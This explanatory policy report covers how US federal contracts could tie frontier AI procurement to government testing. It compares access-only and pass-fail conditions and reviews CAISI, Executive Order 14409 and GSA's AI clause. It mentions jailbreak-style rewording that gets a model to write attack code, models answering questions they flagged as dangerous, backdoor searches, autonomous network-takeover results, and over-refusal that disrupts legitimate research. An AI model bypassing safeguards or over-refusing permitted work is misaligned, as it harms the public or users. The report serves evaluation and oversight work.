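# Access-only and pass-fail testing conditions in US federal AI contracts

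## How the US government tests and buys frontier AI models

The US government tests some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, and also buys them for its own use. Different officials handle testing and buying, under different rules. A testing condition in a federal contract would link the two by requiring a developer that wants the government's business to let the government test its model. Under an access-only condition, the developer would hand over the model before deployment, but the contract would attach no consequence to the results. Under a pass-fail condition, poor results could make the developer lose the contract or prevent an agency from using the model.

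As of late 2026, developers take part in federal testing by agreement, and no general rule requires them to take part in order to sell to an agency. There are proposals to tie contracts to testing.

### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is developers' main point of contact for testing. It is a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Joe Biden. In August 2024 the institute reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give NIST access to its major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same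 report notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to favour innovation over what he called "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes its work as much the same as before. The center was to help companies write voluntary security standards, particularly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemistry. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its other tasks: making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and searching foreign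 systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

In autumn 2026 the center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order. The center's current agreements with developers predate the change and use the name CAISI.

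Those agreements now cover five companies. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and do related research with the developers. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models.

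Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST explains. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a commercial model to do. If a tester asks a model with safeguards to break into a server and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could have done it. Reducing the safeguards therefore makes sense for finding out what a model is capable of. It is a problem for a purchasing agency, because the agency would buy the model with its safeguards on and the test results describe a different version.

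DualChem is a recent example of such testing. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, released this benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) in October 2026, having developed it with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure can serve a harmless or a harmful end. The aim is to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows, and to find where safeguards are lacking. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly. Models that had flagged a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions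 private so that developers cannot train on them. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, left it to the government to decide what should follow from the results.

CAISI's agreements don't require anyone to act on test results. NIST presents information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" as the benefits, so a developer may fix a weakness that CAISI finds or decide that it is tolerable. The government is certain to gain only knowledge, and only from companies that have agreed to provide it.

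CAISI does this work with little money and no settled leadership. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned within months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director and that the center is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has. The think tank Third Way has put the figure at $15 million. Either budget is very small for testing every major American developer's models, and a condition that sent the center more models would need to come with more staff.

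CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so their account is the only evidence for the claim. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president might raise the center's profile and perhaps bring it funding.

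The same report says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety performance of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. DualChem still came out in October, though under Scale's name, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft methods document on 24 November. CAISI therefore still tells the public something about how to test, but it no longer publishes how named models did, which an outsider would need to know to check a contract decision that rested on a test.

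### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

A second route for testing opened in 2026, with security agencies playing the larger role. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually able to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which addresses testing in section 3.

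It gives the job to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). Within 60 days, they were to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet the threshold, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials.

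The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer find out whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the window comes before the release to these partners, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

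Two features of this text matter for any contract condition modelled on it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave a novice real help with a pathogen would not become a covered model through its score. Section 3 also doesn't mention procurement or specify what should happen if a test finds something alarming. It resembles a condition that requires access for testing but attaches no consequences to the results, except that here the developer chooses whether to grant access.

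The order does not name CAISI. It gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

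The framework was due on 1 August 2026. A White House official said the government had completed it by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. That text may not have been final, since Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the companies as reviewing a current draft. Two days later Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

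The White House chose not to publish it. The text was still unavailable on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it. Public knowledge of the contents therefore rests on unnamed people with knowledge of the meetings, most of it through Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On their account:

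- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside it.
- During the review the models sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Nolan took this to mean that even the developer's own staff would face restrictions.
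- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency owns it.
- Companies should submit models that are close to launch, and not early versions.

If these reports are right, the framework departs from the order by covering "national security risks", a broader category than cyber capability, and by applying only to closed models, a limit that does not appear in section 3. Excluding open models also fits poorly with the concern about foreign rivals because, as Nolan observes, it leaves out the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The text is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how the review relates to CAISI's agreements, or whether a developer that has satisfied one has satisfied the other.

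Some critics dispute that the framework is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners instead of holding the open launch it had planned. It released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration had signalled its assent. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes from these episodes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 launch. Adam Thierer of R Street,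 who objects to the framework because he favours lighter regulation, also refers to a "de facto licensing regime".

The argument shows that a developer has reason to fear refusing, but not that the order created the power, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and export controls rest on other law. A company that already hands over its models for fear of something worse would give up little by accepting an access-only condition in a contract, and the government would have a written duty in place of an informal understanding.

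On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge of internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. It involves no government testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signers are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The auditor works for the company, whereas under a contract condition the government, as customer, would do the testing itself or choose who did.

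### How an agency buys a model

The effect of a testing condition depends on when the agency introduces it. An agency that wants a model to summarise benefit claims, for example, normally starts with a solicitation, a document that tells bidders what it wants to buy, on what terms, and how it will choose. The solicitation lists the evaluation factors, such as price, technical quality and past performance. The agency has to judge offers by those factors, and a losing bidder can protest if the agency uses others. A bidder could therefore challenge a testing requirement added after the bids came in.

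Before signing, the contracting officer (the official with authority to commit the government to a contract) makes a responsibility determination, a finding that the bidder has the money, capacity and record of integrity to do the work. This determination is about the company, whereas the evaluation factors are for comparing proposals, so a bidder with the best proposal can still lose the contract at this stage. The award is the government's selection of a winner and its entry into a binding contract with it.

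After the award, the contract's clauses, or terms, bind the contractor. They can require it to do things for as long as the contract runs, such as reporting security incidents or opening its records to inspection. For AI, this stage is in one respect more useful than the stage before the award, because a contract may last for years and the developer may replace the model several times in that period. A test done before the award covers only the version on offer then.

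Some clauses carry a flow-down, which requires the contractor to pass the term on to its subcontractors and suppliers. An agency may get a model through a cloud provider or software reseller and have no contract with the developer. A duty to submit the model for testing would then bind the seller, which may be unable to hand over an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards. Only a flow-down would extend the duty to the developer, which can do both.

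The government can end a contract early by terminating it for convenience, when it decides that stopping is in its own interest. It then generally pays for the work done and reasonable costs of winding up. It can also terminate for default (for "cause", in contracts for commercial products) when the contractor has failed to do what it promised, and the contractor may then owe damages. A developer that promised only access would have kept its promise by providing it, however badly the model performed. An agency that wanted to drop the model over the results alone would have to terminate the contract for convenience or stop using the model.

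Federal buying and testing of AI models already overlap on USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA) where agencies can try out models from different developers. GSA also negotiates contracts from which other agencies can order. On 18 March 2026, CAISI and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI helps GSA and its partner agencies work out how to evaluate models on USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work will produce guidelines on how to assess models before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the plans also include checklists that other agencies can adopt.

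In CAISI's agreements with developers, "pre-deployment" means before the public can use the model. In the GSA work, it means before an agency uses the model, which may by then have been on sale for months. The GSA tests cover performance, security and functionality in the daily work of federal staff, so a model could do very well on them and still give dangerous help to a chemist with bad intentions, or do poorly and be harmless. The memorandum, as NIST describes it, gives purchasers better methods and leaves the decision to buy with them. It places no duty on developers, although GSA was at the same time circulating a draft contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate the AI systems it buys.

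## What an access-only and a pass-fail condition each require

CAISI tests models with their developers' consent. A federal contract term could make testing mandatory, and its wording would determine how much the developer must do. Even if two terms both require "testing," a developer could be paid in full under one and rejected under the other for the same model.

### Four questions about any testing condition

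Four questions are enough to tell the possible terms apart:

1. What must the developer hand over, and when?
2. Who judges the model, and by what standard?
3. What follows from a poor result?
4. Does that consequence attach to the award, to the government's use of the model, or to its public release?

An access-only condition requires the developer to give government testers its model before deployment. The contract specifies in detail what access they get, which may include a version of the model with reduced safeguards. The testers report what they find, but they don't need a pass mark because the developer keeps the contract whatever the report contains.

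A developer can still break an access-only condition by withholding the model. If the solicitation makes access a requirement for bidding, the agency has to turn away a bidder that refuses. If the contract requires access after the award, refusal is a breach and the agency can terminate for default. A developer could also comply in name only, by delivering the model two days before launch or giving testers an account that blocks their automated tools. A workable clause therefore has to specify the model version, the date, the length of the testing period and the technical means of access.

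An access-only condition also does not restrict what the government can do outside the contract. Officials who learn of a weakness can warn the people exposed to it or press the developer to fix it, and the agency can still stop using the model or end the contract for convenience.

A pass-fail condition has to cover all four questions. It needs someone with the authority to judge the model, a standard to judge it against, and a rule that connects the judgement to a consequence. The standard might be a score on a benchmark, the absence of any finding above a certain severity, or an official's overall opinion. The result can affect which contractor the agency chooses (an award gate) or, later, determine whether the agency may switch the model on (a use gate). A use gate can apply again each time the developer replaces the model.

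Both of these apply only to companies that seek or hold federal contracts, so neither is a release gate, which would bind every developer. A developer that fails an award gate can still sell the same model to banks, hospitals and the general public. A contract could include a promise not to release the model publicly until it had passed, but that would bind only the companies that signed, and the sanction for breaking it would be loss of the contract or damages. The government would need legal authority to impose a release gate on companies that had signed no contract.

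### One serious finding in a $50 million contract

Suppose an agency plans to spend $50 million over 25 months, or $2 million a month, on a model that summarises benefit claims. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, bid. The agency scores Alder's proposal 85 out of 100 and Birch's 87. Alder lets the government test its model, but Birch refuses. The testers find one serious problem with Alder's model. Even with the safeguards on, it writes working attack code against a common type of server after a few rewordings of a request. This doesn't affect how well the model summarises claims.

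| Term | Alder (tested, one serious finding) | Birch (refuses testing) |
|---|---|---|
| No testing term | Loses, 85 to 87 | Wins the contract |
| Access only | Wins the contract and may start at once | Ineligible |
| Evaluation credit of 5 points | Wins, 90 to 87, and may start at once | Eligible, but loses |
| Use gate | Wins the contract, but the agency may not use the model until it passes a retest | Cannot accept the terms |
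| Award gate | Ineligible until it passes a retest | Ineligible |

Under the access-only condition, the agency buys a model with a known flaw and turns away one it knows nothing about. This is defensible, though it may look perverse, because Birch's model could have the same flaw or a worse one, and the government now has a finding it can pass to Alder and the owners of the servers. The result under evaluation credit is harder to defend, because Alder gets five points for taking a test that went badly, and those points win it the contract. An agency could avoid this by giving credit for good results instead of participation, but it would then have to define a good result, which is the hard part of a pass-fail condition.

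The two gates differ most in what a repair costs. If Alder needs two months to fix the flaw and pass a retest, the use gate holds up $4 million of work. If the agency pays by use, Alder loses that money, and if it pays a flat subscription, the agency spends $4 million on a model it can't use. Under the award gate, the agency has no eligible bidder when the results arrive, so it may wait for Alder or reopen the competition. Alder could lose nothing if the agency waits, but if the competition reopens, a third developer could win the whole $50 million contract before Alder is ready.

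If Alder replaced its model in the tenth month, a use gate or an access duty could cover the new version, provided the clause said so, but an award gate could not.

Under every term in the table, Alder may sell the flawed model to anyone else, and the agency's own staff are unlikely to use a claims summariser to attack servers. In this case an award gate would give the agency little protection against the flaw. Its main effect would be to give Alder a financial reason to fix it.

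An agency could make passing a condition of award in two ways. It could list a pass as a minimum requirement in the solicitation, where every bidder would see it, or it could treat a bad result as grounds for finding the bidder not responsible. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, restated the agency's rules for the second route in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. The contracting officer must notify the bidder in writing and include the basis for the decision, so that the bidder can correct the problem before future competitions. Officers must also avoid repeated findings based on the same past performance information, because they could amount to "de facto debarment", a ban from federal business without the procedure that a formal ban requires.

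Both rules would complicate a gate applied through the responsibility determination. An officer could hardly give Alder a useful written basis for the decision if the benchmark were classified. If one agency after another rejected Alder over the same finding, the effect would be close to a ban. The rule against such repeated rejections might not strictly apply, because a test result may not count as past performance information, but the concern behind the rule would still apply. Stating the requirement openly in the solicitation avoids much of this, provided the government is willing to publish the standard.

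### Where the existing proposals fall

The least demanding of the main proposals involves no contract. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model that has materially new capabilities before deploying it generally. They made this suggestion on 5 May 2026, when the administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review. Dean Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas.

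Under the plan, poor results would have no consequences for the developer, which could still release the model on schedule. But if CAISI concluded that the model would expose critical infrastructure or government bodies to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could use an existing federal fund to help the likely victims find and fix their weaknesses. Access can therefore be useful without a pass mark, as long as someone is ready to act on the information in the time available.

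Ball and Frazier chose a voluntary scheme partly because they doubted that the president could impose a compulsory one. They considered three statutes that might support compulsory vetting. They dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because relying on them would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject. The third, the Defense Production Act, lets the government prioritise defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. In their view, forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't clearly fall under any of those powers. President Biden had relied on the Act to require AI testing in 2023, but they thought it unlikely to provide a stable basis for a new regime.

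That objection is much weaker against a contract term, because a bidder agrees to the term in exchange for the business. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, made this point seven weeks later in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). She argued that federal buying could turn the framework in Executive Order 14409 into a mandate, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Agencies already have solicitations, evaluation factors, responsibility determinations and contract clauses, none of which requires a power to license.

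Tillipman says a preference for tested models could take two forms. One is a "floor", a minimum condition that a vendor must meet to be eligible for the award. The other is a "discriminator", a scoring advantage for a vendor that takes part in testing, such as a better technical rating or a lower assessment of risk. The discriminator corresponds to evaluation credit. She calls the floor "pass/fail", which can mislead because a vendor may pass just by taking part. A floor that any tested model clears, whatever its results, is an access-only condition. It becomes an award gate only when the vendor also needs a good result.

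Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recommended a pass-fail condition in a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026. It proposed making federal contracts conditional on completing a pre-deployment evaluation and "receiving a greenlight for release" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The evaluation would follow methods from NIST and CAISI. ARI would apply the wider regime to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. It wanted the review to cover cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also suggested considering further subjects, such as self-replication and the subversion of human oversight.

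The greenlight makes ARI's proposal an unusual hybrid. It is an award gate because the consequence attaches to federal contracts, but the judgement concerns release to everyone. A claims agency applying it to Alder would check whether the government had approved the model for the public, not whether the model was safe for summarising claims in a government office. Without that approval, Alder would lose the $50 million even if the agency's own use carried almost no risk. Alder could still release the model and give up federal work, unless some other part of ARI's program prevented it. In its letter, ARI also asked for compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act and for an enforcement office, established with Congress, that could impose civil penalties.

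ARI gave CAISI "at a minimum" a technical advisory role until Congress could create a dedicated agency, but it did not specify who would issue the greenlight or what level of danger would prevent one. It is also unclear whether a refusal would cover only the tested model or all of the company's models, and a contract clause would have to specify which. ARI preferred to select companies for oversight, arguing that thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon become obsolete. If contract eligibility were also decided by company, a bad result for Alder's newest model could block an agency from buying an older one that had passed. If it were decided by model, Alder could keep most of its federal revenue by selling the older version.

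Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method, that accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and that the NSA's threat information stay in a confidential annex. Agencies would then rely on a standard that bidders and courts could understand, though the test questions would stay secret to prevent gaming. Her design would suit an access-only or a pass-fail condition, but it matters much more for a pass-fail condition, where a losing bidder needs to know what it failed.

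Neither ARI nor Ball and Frazier asked for a contractual access-only condition, but their proposals could be combined into one. It would use the contract as leverage, as ARI wanted, to secure the short testing period without a pass mark that Ball and Frazier described.

### GSA's clause, in draft and as issued

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the closest thing to a general testing term in civilian contracts. GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a revised one in June, and issued the clause on 28 September. Most of it is about protecting government data, but it also gives the government rights to test a model and to stop using it. GSA kept those rights through the revisions.

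The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to run automated assessments of an AI system "as deployed and configured for government users", at any time and with its own benchmarks. The government could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. The contractor had to supply the tools and interfaces needed for these tests. The government could share the results to help the contractor fix problems, but did not have to reveal its benchmarks or methods. It could also suspend use of the system until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with "performance issues".

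The draft didn't mention CAISI or require anyone to submit an unreleased model. It covered the product that federal staff would use, which might differ from the public version. Another term barred the system from refusing government requests because of the developer's own discretionary policies. A government configuration without those refusals could behave quite differently from the commercial product. That is a good reason for an agency to test its own configuration, but it also means the results might be of little use in judging the safety of the public release.

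The draft came closest to advance access in its rules on replacing models. A contractor would have had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the version in use. The agency would have had time to compare the two versions, but the new one might already have been on public sale, so the agency might not have learned about a dangerous capability before everyone else did.

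Contractors objected to much of the draft. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) traces the draft to a planned update of the Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial goods and services. The revised draft of 17 June was open for comment until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It required the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026), and it capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system.

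The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments, with the same list of subjects and the same open-ended reference to other factors. The June draft still tied the right to suspend use of a model to performance issues, but the final version lets the government suspend use "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An agency therefore no longer has to point to a performance problem, let alone a failed test.

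Other parts of the clause became narrower. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause now applies only when the government is buying a system in which a large language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It generally excludes a contractor's internal back-office tools. A duty to use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective replaced the detailed duty to follow "unbiased AI principles".

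By the four questions, GSA's clause falls between an access-only condition and a complete use gate. The government may test the model in service, is the sole judge, and may stop using the model. But the clause sets no score that would require the government to stop or protect the developer from suspension. In the $50 million example, an agency that found the flaw in Alder's model through its own tests could stop using the model immediately or keep using it. A use gate would remove that choice and define how Alder could return the model to service.

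The open list of subjects also means that the government judges by a standard nobody outside it knows. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She accepted that the government should test for bias, but worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors whose output they disliked. This vagueness would be worse in a pass-fail condition, where a result could decide an award.

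A bad test result is also not necessarily a breach. Under the issued clause, if the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor can owe the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order. If Alder's whole contract were a single order, the cap would be $12.5 million. But the agency would have to show that Alder had broken a promise, and a duty to use reasonable efforts towards accuracy is not a promise that nobody can trick the model into writing attack code, so suspension would be the easier remedy.

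A duty to submit an unreleased model for testing also has to reach the model's developer. The final clause requires contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as FedScoop reports. That makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but when a reseller runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, and a testing duty passed on in the same way would not reach it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors can be responsible for meeting the clause's requirements even when they don't control the underlying model. A testing duty could therefore fall on the reseller alone.

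An agency can also adopt such a term quickly. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts, and left formal rulemaking for later. The clause took effect on 19 October for new solicitations. GSA planned to add it to its standing supply contracts through mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Contracting officers may also add it to other existing contracts, but Koses specifies that they must provide "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value to the contractor in return. GSA could add an access-only or pass-fail condition by the same route.

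### Whether required access would become a required pass

Ball and Frazier told developers that a voluntary scheme was the option most likely to prevent a mandatory one. Tillipman instead expects voluntary schemes to become mandatory in practice. In her account, agencies mostly lack the expertise, test facilities and classified information to assess a frontier model themselves, so they rely on a central assessment. Developers that have been through it can then cite it in their bids. Without any licensing law, an agency may first give these bidders a scoring advantage and later make the assessment a condition of eligibility.

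Her evidence comes from two earlier programs. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as White House budget office guidance on how agencies should authorise cloud services. Companies soon needed FedRAMP authorisation in practice to sell those services to the government, and Congress later wrote the program into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. Defence contracts can now require a supplier to hold a particular CMMC level.

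These examples are good evidence that optional participation can become compulsory, but weaker evidence that a duty to give access will turn into a duty to pass. FedRAMP authorised services from the start, and a supplier either holds a CMMC level or lacks it. Both programs already had a standard, and more suppliers later had to meet it. An access-only condition has no such standard. Before it could become a pass-fail condition, someone would have to decide which findings were bad enough for a company to lose a contract.

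That decision is harder for frontier models than for cloud security. A cloud provider that falls short can add the missing controls, and everyone agrees that more security is better. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is based on how capable a model is at cyber operations, and Tillipman describes the "covered" designation as a risk label, not a seal of approval. Yet the order also directs CISA to help agencies and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An agency that defends networks could treat crossing the threshold as a reason to buy a model, while one that handles benefit claims might treat it as a reason for caution. A government-wide pass-fail condition would need a separate standard for safeguards, or different rules for different uses.

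Contract requirements can also be weakened. Tillipman acknowledges that industry pressure narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. Although an executive order supported GSA's "unbiased AI principles," most of the language disappeared between March and September 2026. The same revision expanded the government's power to suspend a model. Developers may therefore weaken duties they find costly or unclear while the government's discretion expands.

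Because of that discretion, an access-only condition could become a gate more directly than FedRAMP did. Suppose the claims agency has an access-only condition and GSA's clause in the same contract, and its contracting officer receives the report on Alder's model. As Tillipman observes, no agency wants to be responsible for choosing the model that later causes a major cyber incident. The officer can suspend the model at any time, without anyone amending the access-only condition or setting a pass mark. Under the terms FedScoop quotes, the officer wouldn't have to cite the report either.

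## Whether test results can support a pass or a fail

An agency that turned Alder away over a test result would be relying on three premises:

1. The test measures the risk that the agency wants to avoid.
2. The pass mark sits where that risk becomes too great to accept.
3. The model that the testers examined is the model that people will use.

If any of these is false, a bad score may still be worth knowing, but it is a poor reason to move $50 million of business from one company to another.

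### What a model should fail for

The simplest pass-fail condition would fail any model that was too good at something dangerous. For hacking, that would exclude the models a cyber-defence agency most wants, because the skill that finds a way in for an attacker also finds the holes a defender has to close. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An agency looking for holes in its own network would want one of the Astra models, but if taking control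 counted as a fail, it could buy only Sol of the three.

A gate therefore has to test something other than skill. It could test the safeguards, by measuring how hard a user has to work to get dangerous help. It could test security, meaning how well the developer protects the model against theft or hijacking, which is close to what federal reviews of cloud services already cover. Or it could test for harmful actions that nobody requested, such as attacking a computer outside the task. These need different tests, and which one matters depends on how the agency uses the model. Alder's flaw is a safeguard failure that claims staff are unlikely to trigger. If the model could edit claims records by itself, the agency would worry more about unrequested actions.

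Safeguards are hard to score because a model that refused every request would get full marks but be useless. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the software company LatchBio complains that models refuse so readily that they already disrupt legitimate research. A good test must also check that the model helps when it should. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tries to do this for hacking. It splits work on each of 430 software vulnerabilities into three phases (analysing the flaw, demonstrating it, and writing a working exploit) and scores how much a response reduces the effort still needed for an attack. For a smaller set of tasks with working test environments, the researchers also checked whether the answers were correct. They concluded that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

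Scale AI's DualChem has a similar design. Experts wrote its chemistry questions to be realistic and ambiguous, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that they found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts' ratings.

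DualChem's accuracy scores would not make a good pass mark, because a model that answers more questions correctly is more useful to honest and dishonest chemists alike. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much more the model helps a novice than an ordinary web search does. A pass-fail test could instead score whether the model refused more often as questions became more dangerous. Someone would then have to rate the danger of every question, and a company that failed would have reason to dispute the ratings.

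### How much ten runs can show

Language models don't behave the same way every time, so testers repeat a test. In April 2026 AISI tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later checkpoint, meaning a newer saved version of the same model, finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

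Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, the share of successes over a very large number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. Two models with identical true rates would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI had better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before.

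Suppose a contract failed any model that succeeded in at least half of its ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 45% should pass, but it would fail about half the time. A stricter rule would fail the model if any run succeeded. The chance of passing would then be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of runs.

| True success rate | Chance of passing, 10 runs | Chance of passing, 59 runs |
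|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | Almost nil |

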